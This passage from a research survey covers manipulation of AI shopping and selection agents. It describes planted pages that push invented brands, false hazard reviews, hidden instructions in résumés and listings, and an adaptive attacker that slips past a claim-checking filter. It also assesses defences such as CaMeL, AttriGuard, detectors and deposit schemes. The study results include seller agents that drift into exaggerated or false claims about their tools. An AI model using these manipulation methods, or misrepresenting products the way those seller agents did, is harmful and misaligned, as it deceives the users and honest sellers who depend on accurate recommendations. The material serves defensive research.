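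The figure of more than 18% that CBS News took from Podqi's research seems to count something different. Clubic describes answers that showed the user a fake or abandoned site, while CBS News describes answers that "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid one. The higher figure may therefore include answers for which the chatbot read such a site but never showed it to the user, though neither outlet confirms this. If it does, 9% is the better measure of how often shoppers saw bad sites, and 18% is the better measure of how often chatbots drew on them.

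Even 9% overstates the rate of fraud. Daily Pakistan reports that 367 of the 718 websites Podqi classed as risky were inactive. A criminal could buy an inactive address later, but nobody can lose money there today. Podqi also chose the brands and questions in advance and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. It used different AI models to classify the sites in its two rounds of testing.

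*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, from another security firm, Netcraft, reports a much lower figure. Netcraft asked four AI tools for the login pages of large banks and retailers, and found malicious links 1.7% of the time. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Netcraft asked about logins rather than shops.

In Podqi's results, questions about a brand's regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers. These included answers about around forty brands that had no local shop, when the chatbot should have said that none existed. The simpler question of where to buy a brand produced risky sites in only 6% of answers, but just one of those 82 risky answers contained a warning. Across all questions, 57% of the answers with a risky site presented it as a place to buy, and 9% warned about it.

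CBS News describes a case in which Perplexity called a copy of the clothing brand Stussy's online shop the official website. A model's statement that a site is official is therefore weak evidence that it is. Before an agent pays, its software could compare the shop's web address with a list that the brand or the platform maintains. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the page looks, but somebody has to update the list when a retailer closes or changes hands.

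### Planted pages that recommend an invented brand

A planted page can create trust in an unknown name, so the attacker doesn't have to copy a shop that people already trust. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster exposed companies that sell this as a service. They posted fake reviews online, and within hours an invented brand appeared among the top recommendations of leading Chinese AI assistants. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes the case and measures how easily such pages influence a model.

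Luo and Chen's benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 real products and services in 15 categories. For each one, they wrote a shopper's question and saved ten pages that a search engine returned. They then replaced the main real brand on some of the pages with an invented one and left the rest of the text almost unchanged. The pages contained no instruction to the AI. They counted a model as fooled if the invented brand appeared in its answer. The invented brand never appeared in 275 trials with the original pages.

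When the researchers altered the first three pages, the twelve models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the brand in 40.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 47.6%. These figures include answers that listed the invented brand second or lower. It came first in 5% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, and that range is the better estimate for an agent that buys its first choice.

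A single altered page had much effect only when it was the first search result. In that position, it fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time. In lower positions, the rate averaged 1% to 4% across six models. The tests covered only these six open-weight models and three categories of electronics and appliances, where models were hardest to fool. A single page might fool models more often when they are choosing a restaurant.

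Getting to the top of the results may be easier than it sounds, because more than half of the first results came from forums, blogs and similar sites where anyone with an account can post. However, FORGE altered pages that a search engine had already ranked, and a new post on the same site might rank much lower. The altered pages also replaced the real brand with an invented one. When Luo and Chen kept the real brand and added a paragraph about the invented one, fewer models recommended the invented brand. Pages written entirely around the invented brand worked best on eleven of the twelve models.

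With the first three pages altered, models recommended invented restaurants in 81.7% of cases, but invented hotels and other hospitality businesses in only 31.7% and invented phones and computers in only 22.8%. Models resisted better in categories where they tended to name the same real brands when given no pages. This fits the idea that familiarity with real brands protects them, though the comparison rests on only 15 categories. If so, an independent hotel would be easier to displace than a famous chain, and an honest newcomer would be at the same disadvantage as a fake.

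Reasoning had a mixed effect. Switching it off reduced how often two small models were fooled, by 18 points for one and 9 for the other. But when a model detected the invented brand and rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it was fooled. Brief reasoning may mostly produce arguments for whatever the pages recommend, while longer reasoning sometimes uncovers the problem. The difference in length isn't enough to establish this, since a model may write more because it has already flagged the brand as suspect.

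The models also added claims of their own. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro praised an invented screen protector with claims about its popularity that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. A user who read such an answer would think many independent people had approved the product, when the only source was a planted name.

Luo and Chen tested four defences against three altered pages:

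| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands | Rose by 10.5 percentage points | Not given |
| Allow only brands the model names without search | Removed 95% | 68% |
| Allow only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | 63% |
| Put pages with editorial control first and open forums last | Removed 17% | None |

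The warning made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse, raising the rate at which its answers named the brand by 44 points. Luo and Chen think the warning drew the model's attention to a name it would otherwise have passed over. Part of the rise could come from the scoring, which counts any answer that contains the name. They checked that answers in the main test recommended the brand, but a model told to be suspicious may name a brand to warn against it.

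Reordering the pages was the only defence that didn't harm real recommendations. It might work better in practice than it did here, because FORGE altered the first three pages regardless of who published them. An attacker can post on a forum but usually can't rewrite a newspaper article, so the pages moved to the top would more often be genuine.

The test favored the rule that a brand must appear on four pages, because the researchers had altered only three. An adaptive attacker would plant a fourth. The rule treats each page as an independent source, just as an average rating treats each account as a separate person, but one author can write all four pages. The count would be better evidence if the agent required four publishers with no common owner and ignored sites where anyone can post, but this would also exclude a small hotel that only its guests have written about.

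## Defences that filter text or constrain the agent

A platform can check whether sources agree by counting how many pages name a brand, but most defences examine a single piece of text or the action that followed from it. Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences in full and found that each checks one of three things: where the text came from, how much it changed the decision, or whether the resulting action serves the user. They propose a fourth check, whether the speaker is allowed to make that claim about that subject.

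A lie about a rival is a useful test for all four. Suppose hotel C uses its verified account to state falsely in its own listing that hotel A has closed.

### Where did the text come from?

CaMeL tracks the origin of data and follows a design described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). A model that can use tools reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before it sees any outside text. For the hotel request, the program might search for hotels, have a second model judge from each description how quiet the hotel is, pick the best one and pay. The second model reads outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with its source, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, this requires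 no change to the model, so operators can use CaMeL with a model whose weights they can't see.

The design is effective against commands. A review may contain an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger, but the program has no step for sending it and the review can't add one. If the task does involve sending an email, the policy can require that the recipient's address come from the user.

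But the hotel's name can't come from the user, who asked the agent to find one. Louck and colleagues point out that this leaves two possible policies. A policy that accepts only names supplied by the user forces the agent to refuse the task, while one that accepts names from the catalogue allows hotel C as well as hotel A. The lie about A is also correctly labelled as coming from C's listing.

### How much did it change the decision?

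AttriGuard weakens the outside text, has the agent decide again, and compares the two decisions. If the agent transfers money after reading a review but not after reading the weakened version, the review may have taken control of the agent, and the system can block the transfer.

This is close to the comparison that defines a manipulated choice, and it has the same limit. It can show that a text caused a choice, but not that it did so improperly.

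AttriGuard accepts this limit and gives the example of a user who tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page properly determines who gets the email, so the paper counts content as an attack only if it gains control over the agent beyond what the user authorised. Hotel C's lie gives the hotel no such control, because the user had already authorised the agent to book any of the three hotels.

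AttriGuard is also expensive for short decisions. In the package tests by Louck and colleagues, it needed four model calls per choice and cost 7.3 times as much as an undefended agent. Its developers report that it roughly doubles the text processed on longer tasks.

### Does the action serve the user?

Task Shield extracts the instructions from what an agent reads and scores whether each one contributes to the user's goals. An instruction to post a customer's address publicly contributes nothing to booking a hotel, so the agent should ignore it. The lie about hotel A contains no instruction, so Task Shield has nothing to score. The booking that follows also appears to serve the user's goals, because the user asked for a hotel.

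Even a plain command to book hotel C might pass Task Shield's check, since it does contribute to booking a hotel. In Wang and colleagues' shopping tests, hidden commands succeeded more than twice as often when they promoted the kind of product the user wanted. Those tests didn't include Task Shield, but they suggest that a check on goals is weakest against the attacks that matter most to an agent that chooses for a user.

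### May this speaker make this claim?

The standing check breaks a claim into four parts: who is speaking, whom the claim is about, what kind of claim it is, and what value it asserts. The platform already knows the speaker, because it recorded who published the entry. A language model extracts the other parts from the text. A simple rule then decides:

A claim is allowed if the speaker is its subject, or if the platform has authorised the speaker to make that kind of claim.

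Suppose the publisher of a software package called poolwarden includes two sentences in its description: "our package handles load" and "their package is frozen", which refers to a rival package, connreef. The check allows the first sentence, even if poolwarden fails under load, because the publisher is describing its own package. It rejects the second, even if connreef is frozen, because the registry has not authorised the publisher to report on the maintenance of other packages. The defence then deletes the rejected sentence, keeps the rest of the description, and has the agent decide again.

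Louck and colleagues compared this defence with others on 131 false claims that had succeeded against one of two models and 348 honest pairs of JavaScript packages. They wrote their own policies for CaMeL, because its developers supply none for a package registry.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest selections disturbed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then delete the flagged sentence | 130 | 0 |
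| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL's strict policy stopped every attack by refusing every task. CaMeL might do better with a policy that prevented one listing's text from affecting how the agent evaluates another, but none of the three policies the researchers tried did this. AttriGuard's verdict changed in 16% of cases when it was given identical input twice, so some of the disturbance in its row may be noise.

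The zero in the top row is good evidence that the check seldom affects honest sellers, but weak evidence that deleting a sentence does no harm, because the check led to a deletion in only three of the 348 pairs. When Louck and colleagues deleted every sentence their software marked, without consulting the check first, they altered 98 honest cases across two models, and the agent's choice changed in 12 of them. The check would therefore do more harm in a catalogue where honest sellers often mention their rivals. This may be true of hotels, which often advertise that they are closer to the station than a neighbouring hotel.

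The check did less well on the panel of thirteen other models, which had picked the attacker's package in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%). After the software deleted the false sentence, 44 of those 426 choices (10.3%) still went to the attacker. That is about 5% of all 840 decisions, if the deletion caused no new bad choices among the rest. Some of the 44 were probably ordinary mistakes, like the 28 that remained when the whole description was removed. The 44 were spread unevenly across the models, and Phi-4 still picked the attacker's package in 14 of 59 cases. The researchers had predicted that the attack would survive on at most one of the thirteen models, but it survived on seven.

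The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker, a language model that knew how the check worked and tried to write claims that would get past it. Of its 30 templates, 27 got past the check in every case tried. When the researchers showed an agent 29 of the templates, only 6 of 348 decisions changed, because the wording that escaped the check was mostly too vague to persuade. This is encouraging, but the attacker was the same model that ran the check, and a stronger model or a patient person might write better claims.

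A seller may also have reason to complain when the filter removes a sentence, because whether an honest publisher is flagged depends a good deal on which model the platform uses. On 600 honest pairs, the original extraction model flagged six and a second model flagged four, with only two pairs in common.

### Telling the agent who is speaking

A less drastic defence is to keep every sentence and tell the agent who wrote it. Louck and colleagues tried three versions of this on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

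| What the software does | Attacks that succeed, of 72 | Honest selections changed |
|---|---|---|
| Names the publisher as the speaker | 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warns that the descriptions are unverified | 51 | 9.3% |
| Marks the false sentence and says it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| Deletes the sentence | 0 | 2.6% |

Naming the publisher as the source of the claim had no effect. The model repeated that the publisher had said the rival package was retired, then reasoned as though this were true. Marking the sentence with a note from the platform nearly worked, but the attack still succeeded in three cases because the model unexpectedly took the note as an official warning about the honest package.

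The result also matters for the fence in ResumeShield, which marks an applicant's words as material to assess. Such a label may stop a model from following instructions in a text without making it less likely to accept the text's claims. However, the result comes from only one model, and the attack succeeded against it every time when there was no defence. Labels might help more with a model that already accepts such claims less readily.

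### What the standing check misses

Louck and colleagues name two published attacks that their check can't stop. In ToolHijacker, the attacker tunes the description of its own tool, so the speaker and the subject are the same. Hotel C's false claim to be quiet passes the check for the same reason. The Criteria Attack plants a rule for choosing. For example, a hotel might write that travellers should judge a hotel by its breakfast. This names no particular hotel, so the check has no subject to compare with the speaker.

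Reviews are another gap, because a platform has to let guests describe hotels they don't own. A fake guest who invents bedbugs at hotel A would have the same permission.

### Detectors for instructions

A platform can also screen each text before the agent reads it. A detector's pass rate is the share of attack texts that it scores as harmless. To estimate how well an attack works behind a detector, Zendel and colleagues use a simple product:

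effective success = attack success rate × pass rate

They applied it to the false safety warnings and hidden instructions from their travel tests, using two prompt injection detectors, Lakera Guard and one from ProtectAI.

| Planted text | Success with no detector | Passes ProtectAI | Effective success | Passes Lakera Guard | Effective success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False safety warning | 60.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 78% | 47.1% |
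| Hidden instruction | 66.0% | 54% | 35.7% | 16% | 10.6% |

With Lakera Guard in place, the false warning was more than four times as effective as the instruction. The filter flagged 22% of the false warnings, but it also flagged 8% of genuine reviews, so probably only part of that 22% reflects an ability to detect false warnings.

The product probably makes both detectors look better than they are, because it treats an attack as a single text that either gets through or doesn't. In these tests, the attacker had planted a quarter of the reviews on the page, and the detectors judged each one separately. If an attacker posts four reviews and each has an independent chance of passing Lakera Guard, at least one would get through about half the time if they contain hidden instructions, and almost always if they contain false warnings. If one surviving review is enough to sway the agent, the true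 success rates are well above 10.6% and 47.1%. However, the reviews in a real attack may resemble one another. The detector would then tend to catch or miss them together, and the product would be closer to the truth.

### Detectors for persuasion

SCI-Defense, the system Yu and colleagues tested, looks for persuasion instead of commands. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. The model is instructed to give low scores to ordinary uses, such as one safety certificate or a plain star rating. If any one device scores 0.8 or more, the system flags the listing and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. Two simpler filters look for garbled text and for listings that claim to be relevant to everything.

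Yu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,152 attacks and 5,754 honest texts. It caught 89.6% of the attacks that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and it flagged 1.2% of the honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a listing into the top three.

In a smaller test, the much cruder defence of cutting every description to 500 characters blocked 104 of 105 otherwise successful attacks, the same number as SCI-Defense, and needed no extra model calls. But it did more harm to honest sellers, since 4.5% of their items lost a top-three place when descriptions were cut, and only 0.6% did under SCI-Defense.

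SCI-Defense deliberately doesn't judge whether a claim is true. If hotel C writes "our rooms are quiet", the sentence should score close to zero on all five devices, whether or not a tram line runs outside. This weakness also appeared in the tests, where the system caught only 2.7% of rewrites that added made-up statistics and 0.8% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product. These attacks moved rankings much less than the optimised ones, which were the most effective in the study and which the system does catch.

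It is less clear how well the system would work against someone trying to evade it. Shortening the attacks to the length of an honest description weakened them, with the attacked item reaching the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%. But SCI-Defense did little to stop these shorter attacks, lowering the rate only to between 15% and 19%. Yu and colleagues leave to future work a full test against an attacker who knows the scoring rules. They say the system is already in use at TopCited.ai, a company listed among their affiliations, so an outside evaluation would be welcome.

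*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) describes a detector that learns from its mistakes. In training, a language model receives an original product text and a manipulated version and tries to identify the manipulated one. After every three mistakes, a model compares the pairs that the detector got wrong and revises a written list of rules. To classify a new text, the detector uses the rules and three similar past examples.

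GuardAgent caught 88% of the manipulated Amazon texts and 68% of those from Yelp. It did worst on attacks that replace words with near-synonyms, which are hard to tell from ordinary variation in names. The main test used the same six kinds of attack that GuardAgent had trained on. Yang and colleagues then tried an attack it had not seen, DrunkAgent, and GuardAgent caught every case. This is limited evidence that it can catch unfamiliar attacks, because their published example of DrunkAgent contains rows of exclamation marks and an open command to ignore earlier instructions. They report no test against an attacker who has read GuardAgent's written rules, although reading them would be the natural way to defeat it.

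Both systems could wrongly flag many texts despite their seemingly low false alarm rates, because most texts on a real platform are honest. The last column of the table is a calculation of how many flags would be correct if one text in a hundred were an attack.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Honest texts flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Defense | 92.9% | 1.2% | 44% |
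| GuardAgent on Amazon | 88% | 3% | 23% |
| GuardAgent on Yelp | 68% | 1% | 41% |

In all three cases, most of the flagged sellers would be innocent. SCI-Defense would also demote at least one honest listing in about 11% of users' requests, assuming ten honest listings per request, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% and independent errors. A platform can reasonably use such a flag to choose listings for human review, but not to punish sellers automatically.

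### Requiring a second source

A detector that reads one review at a time cannot determine whether a real guest wrote it, so Zendel and colleagues added an instruction to the agent's system prompt. The agent must treat a safety claim as unverified if very few of the sources make it, or if the accounts behind it are similar in what they write, when they post or how they arrange their reviews. The agent can still include an unverified claim in its answer, but it needs independent support before it rules out a provider.

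They tested the rule on three models and three travel services. The agents chose the invented company in 68.4% of answers without the rule and 3.6% with it. With the rule, the agents still mentioned the false hazard in 98.4% of answers, but they eliminated an honest provider in 4.0%, down from 90.9%. The rule worked least well on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which still chose the invented company in 8.7% of answers.

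The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the rule. One who did could fake agreement by spreading the same false hazard over more accounts and websites, with different dates and wording. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. The agent has only the names, dates and wording on the page to judge whether reports are independent, and the attacker writes all of these. The rule is therefore only as strong as the platform's control over accounts. Faking agreement is expensive where a review requires a paid stay, but it would cost almost nothing in the agent registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, where a rating cost a fraction of a cent on two of the three chains.

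The experiment also contained no true warnings. An agent that ignored every reported hazard would have scored just as well, so the fall to 3.6% doesn't show that the rule helps agents separate true warnings from false ones. If one guest discovers that hotel A's smoke alarms don't work, the rule keeps the agent from acting on the warning until somebody else reports it. This may be acceptable when a person reads the agent's answer, because the agent still mentions the hazard and the person can decide. But an agent that books without asking doesn't give the user that chance, so a better rule for it might be to pause and ask the user whenever an unverified warning concerns the option it is about to book.

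The rule also covers only claims about safety. In the same researchers' earlier tests, false endorsements or detailed comparisons worked better than false claims about hazards on five of six models. An attacker could switch to those, and the rule would not apply.

### Keeping raw reviews away from the deciding model

A designer can limit which parts of a system a claim reaches, instead of judging each claim. For an agent that recommends products from their reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the map-reduce pattern. A separate model call for each review reads it and fills in a short form with fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Software that never sees the reviewers' words then adds up the forms and recommends the products that did best.

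For the hotel request, the form might ask whether the guest found the hotel quiet, clean and close to the station, and allow only "yes", "no" or "not mentioned". If a review of hotel C contains a hidden command to book C, the command can at worst corrupt the answers on that one form. If the review says that hotel A has closed, the claim is left out because the form for hotel C has no field for it. This gives the same protection against lies about rivals as the standing check, but nobody has to work out who made each claim and which hotel it is about.

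The pattern also limits the influence of a few fake reviews to their share of the total. When Zendel and colleagues had agents read a page of 120 reviews directly, four false ones were enough for the invented company to win 74% of answers. With forms, those four would count as four votes out of 120.

This protection depends on tightly limiting what the form can hold. If the model that reads the reviews can write a free summary, that summary can pass a command to the deciding model. A "yes" or a number can't carry a command, but it can still be false. A fake guest who calls hotel C quiet produces the same "yes" as a real one, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a malicious review can still do as much as a well-written favourable one. They suggest the same pattern for résumés, with fields such as years of experience. This would stop an applicant from discrediting the others, but if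 an applicant with two years of Python experience claimed ten, the form would still record ten.

The form loses any information that doesn't fit its categories. Somebody has to choose these before anyone reads the reviews, and a user who doesn't know the product may leave out important ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose categories first, which helps with common concerns but not with surprises, such as building work that began last week. If a guest writes that the back rooms are silent and the front rooms face a tram line, the user needs that detail to choose a room, but the form reduces it to a "yes" or a "no". The form also drops an honest remark that hotel A is quieter than hotel B, along with the lies about rivals. One guest's report of a gas leak counts as a single vote, if the form has a category for it at all. The paper describes these losses but doesn't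 measure how much worse they make the recommendations.

The form also discards the clues that expose fake reviews. Under the corroboration rule, the agent looks for accounts that resemble one another in wording, timing and structure, but a column of ticks shows none of these. An operator who wants both defences has to compare the raw reviews in a separate step, before the forms replace them. That step must also return something too simple to carry a command, such as a list of the reviews to leave out.

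## Competition among manipulators and the rules of the marketplace

If hotel C wins bookings by manipulating agents, the owners of A and B have a reason to try it too. Most experiments on these attacks involve only one manipulator, so the measured success rates may not hold once competitors respond.

### A game between two sellers

Suppose hotels A and C compete for 100 requests a week. When both are honest, the agent books A for 40 requests, C for 40, and neither for the other 20. The table gives invented figures for weekly bookings when one or both manipulate, with A's first and C's second.

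| | C is honest | C manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 40, 40 | 10, 60 |
| A manipulates | 60, 10 | 25, 25 |

If C is honest, A can raise its bookings from 40 to 60 by manipulating. If C manipulates, A can raise them from 10 to 25 by doing the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by manipulating no matter what the other does. But if both manipulate, each gets 25 bookings instead of the 40 it would get if both were honest.

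Both hotels can lose bookings only because the agent makes fewer bookings in total, 50 instead of 80. If it always booked one of the two, evenly matched manipulators would split the requests as before and lose only what they spent on manipulation. Users could still be much worse off, because the agent might no longer be able to tell which hotel suited them.

Nestaas and colleagues (2024) reported experimental results that fit the table. They asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity (running Claude 3 Opus) to choose among four competing products, and varied how many of the four product pages contained an attack. An honest seller could get more recommendations by attacking, however many competitors were already doing so. Yet when all the sellers attacked, they did worse than when none did. The total number of recommendations could fall because a search engine can decline to recommend anything, and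 Claude 3 Opus often did so when several pages contained attacks.

A test with news plugins shows that who benefits from attacks depends on how the agent responds. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a plugin that described itself as neutral and drew on many publishers. A single publisher could get its own plugin chosen by attacking. When several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none, so competition among the attackers helped the honest plugin.

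If an agent could recognise attacks and dropped every option whose listing contained one, sellers would have no reason to plant attacks in their own favour. But hotel C could then get A dropped by posting a crude attack in A's favour among A's reviews.

### When most applicants use the same trick

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of competition among job applicants. They asked GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. The text they added to résumés was either a sentence of praise or an instruction to rank the candidate above the others. They call both prompt injection, although the praise contains no instruction.

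In the first test, all ten applicants had five years of experience and only one résumé contained the added text. The researchers ran 100 rounds of each version.

| Added text | Model | Average places gained | Rounds in which the résumé rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 86.2% |
| Praise | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 | 7.4% |
| Instruction | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.1 | 85.4% |
| Instruction | GPT-4o mini | 2.4 | 59.7% |

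The average starting rank among ten résumés is 5.5, so a manipulator can gain at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek moved the manipulator up by nearly that much.

The researchers then added the text to more and more of the résumés. With DeepSeek, the average gain and the share of résumés that rose both fell steadily, coming close to zero once about eight of the ten contained the text. With GPT-4o mini, instructions showed the same pattern, while praise had little effect however many résumés contained it.

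Part of this decline is simple arithmetic, because not everybody can move up a ranking. If *k* of *N* equal applicants use the trick and the model places all of them above the rest, then:

average gain = (*N* − *k*) / 2

With ten applicants, the gain is 4.5 places for a single manipulator, 2.5 when five manipulate, 1 when eight do, and zero when all ten do. The share of résumés that rose is more informative. If DeepSeek had still placed all eight manipulators above the two honest applicants, about two thirds of the eight would have risen, but almost none did. The model seems to have stopped giving the text much weight when most résumés contained it.

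This suggests that the last honest applicants lose little by staying honest, which makes the situation less bleak than a prisoner's dilemma. But Baxi and colleagues compared each manipulator's rank with its rank when nobody manipulated, and did not measure how applicants who abstained fared.

They also tested pools in which five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. They conclude that a weaker applicant can occasionally overtake stronger ones, which understates their result with DeepSeek, where a single instruction raised a less experienced applicant by an average of 6.5 places. The five less experienced applicants can't have started with an average rank worse than eighth, so if each of them took a turn with the instruction, their average final rank was 1.5 or better. With GPT-4o mini, the instruction raised them 2.6 places and the praise didn't raise them at all.

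The experiment used one job and two models, one of them old, and the résumés differed only in experience. Its results are still worrying for employers, because manipulation works best when only one applicant uses it. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about one résumé in a hundred. At that rate, an applicant who manipulates would be the only one doing so in a pool of ten about 91% of the time.

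### How honest instructions produced dishonest listings

Applicants who hide text know that they are trying to influence the employer's software, but a seller who leaves its listing to an AI agent may not know that the agent has begun to exaggerate. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested in *Toolflation* whether competition alone leads agents to exaggerate.

They took ten real tools from the Apify store that offer Amazon data and ten that offer Instagram data. For each platform they chose 30 products or accounts and 12 facts about them, such as a product's price, which gave 360 questions. They ran every tool in advance, so they knew which tool could answer which question. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four others could answer none.

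Each tool had a seller agent with information about the tool's inputs and one real example of its output. Before each of 19 rounds, the seller received every competitor's description and how often buyers had chosen it, and could rewrite its own description in up to 300 characters. Its only instruction was to get selected more often in the next round. Two buyer agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, then chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tried five models.

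With every model, the sellers began to advertise facts that their tools returned for fewer than half of the products or accounts. The original Amazon descriptions contained 0.4 such claims on average. This rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini sellers also copied the wording of the most popular descriptions, until six of the ten descriptions in one round opened with the same sentence.

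The buyers could then no longer tell the tools apart. In the Gemini markets, they chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. The share of questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, compared with 28% for a random choice. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for a random choice.

With the other four models, the buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it started, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher. Most of the added claims in these markets were true, and they helped the buyers choose among the capable tools. But even mild exaggeration could reduce the best seller's share of the buyers' choices.

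| Sellers' model | Best tool's final share, Amazon | Best tool's final share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (original descriptions) | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

These averages hide large differences between the buyers. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, Claude Code was choosing the best tool 90% of the time by the end, and Codex only 8%.

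No single description caused the collapse in the Gemini markets. For example, one of the Amazon tools is a database of seller contacts that can't answer any of the questions. If only its seller went back to an honest description, the buyer would stop choosing that tool. But if the buyer then picked at random from the other nine, its chance of getting an answer would rise only from 28% to 31%. Evaluators usually compare results with and without one party's material, and here that would make each seller seem to have done little harm. To see the damage, an evaluator has to restore the honest descriptions of all ten tools together.

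The sellers as a group lost nothing, because the buyer always had to choose one of them, but the buyers and the best sellers were worse off. Tang and colleagues connect this to an old argument in economics that if claims cost nothing to make and every seller makes them, buyers learn nothing from them and sellers gain nothing from having a good product.

The collapse would probably be less severe in a real store, because these buyers saw no prices, vendor names or usage counts. A market with mixed seller models might also behave differently. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking, because most of the researchers work at Google, whose own model did worst. In a shorter rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild. However, the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions, and a vendor that profits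 from exaggeration has little reason to add that sentence.

### What a marketplace can verify

A buyer's agent reads sellers' descriptions, but the marketplace can observe what sellers deliver. Tang and colleagues suggest that a tool store display its own record of which facts each tool returns beside the seller's description. They did not test this, but it should work well for tools that the store itself runs. A booking site could similarly publish how often a hotel cancels bookings and how many paying guests request refunds because of noise. The refund rate is only indirect evidence of how quiet the rooms are, but the hotel's owner can't simply type in a better number.

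A marketplace also knows who publishes each listing, but it can check a publisher's standing to make a claim only if it has decided who may make each kind of claim. In the scheme that Louck and colleagues propose for software packages, the registry would mark a package as deprecated, the owner of the original project would name its successor, and recognised security teams would issue warnings.

Somebody would have to settle disputes about these roles, and different registries would have to agree on whose decisions to recognise. The marketplace also has to work out which option a claim is about. Louck and colleagues' software does this by matching names, and two of the five real package pairs it flagged were mistakes because a package's name matched unrelated text. This would be a greater problem for hotels, since many cities have several with "Central" in the name.

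### Making sellers stake money on their claims

When a marketplace can't check claims in advance, it can penalize lying afterwards. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with this rule, using GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Each seller secretly chose whether to make a high-quality or a low-quality product, then chose which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertisement and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying.

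In one version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a claim, a deposit they would forfeit if the claim proved false. A buyer who suspected a lie could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the challenge succeeded. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8.

| What the seller does | Profit without a warrant | Profit with a warrant and a successful challenge |
|---|---|---|
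| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 (no challenge can succeed) |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 (no challenge can succeed) |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$2 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the liar's average profit is 6 − 8*p* dollars. When *p* is more than a quarter, this is less than the $4 that an honest high-quality seller earns, so buyers don't have to challenge every lie.

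Over five runs of each version, warrants reduced average fraudulent sales from 45.8 to 14.0. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the share of fraudulent sales fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and the buyers' total benefit nearly doubled. When Lei and colleagues questioned sellers in the market without warrants, every one planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. A deposit can still deter cheating at that point because the seller can lose it at any time.

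A second set of tests makes the size of this effect uncertain. The researchers let the sellers exchange messages and added news of rising fees, debts or a price war. With warrants, fraud nearly disappeared under the first two pressures, but during the price war it averaged 8.0 sales, compared with 9.8 without warrants. The platform still set every price, so the price war existed only in the messages. The result therefore doesn't show how warrants would perform when competition actually reduces profits. In all the markets with messages but no warrants, fraud averaged fewer than 10 sales, far below the earlier 45.8, so something about the messages apparently reduced fraud at least as much as warrants had.

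The simulation also assumed that a $1 challenge always revealed the truth. That is reasonable for a tool that fails to return a price, but for hotel C, somebody would have to define "quiet", perhaps as a maximum noise level at night, and then judge the evidence after a guest complained.

### Spot checks and appeals

A marketplace can run challenges of its own. Davidson and colleagues recommend spot checks because it would cost too much to test what every listing leads an agent to search for and what it then finds. A spot check deters a seller who is interested only in money if:

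penalty × chance of getting caught > gain from manipulating

In the two-hotel game, manipulation gains a hotel at most 20 bookings a week, worth 600 euros if each booking earns it 30 euros. A site that catches one manipulator in ten each week would need a penalty of more than 6,000 euros to make manipulation unprofitable. An owner who can abandon one account and open another will never pay it, so the site has to collect a deposit beforehand. A deposit that large would also keep out some small, honest hotels, but the site could require a smaller one if it checked more often.

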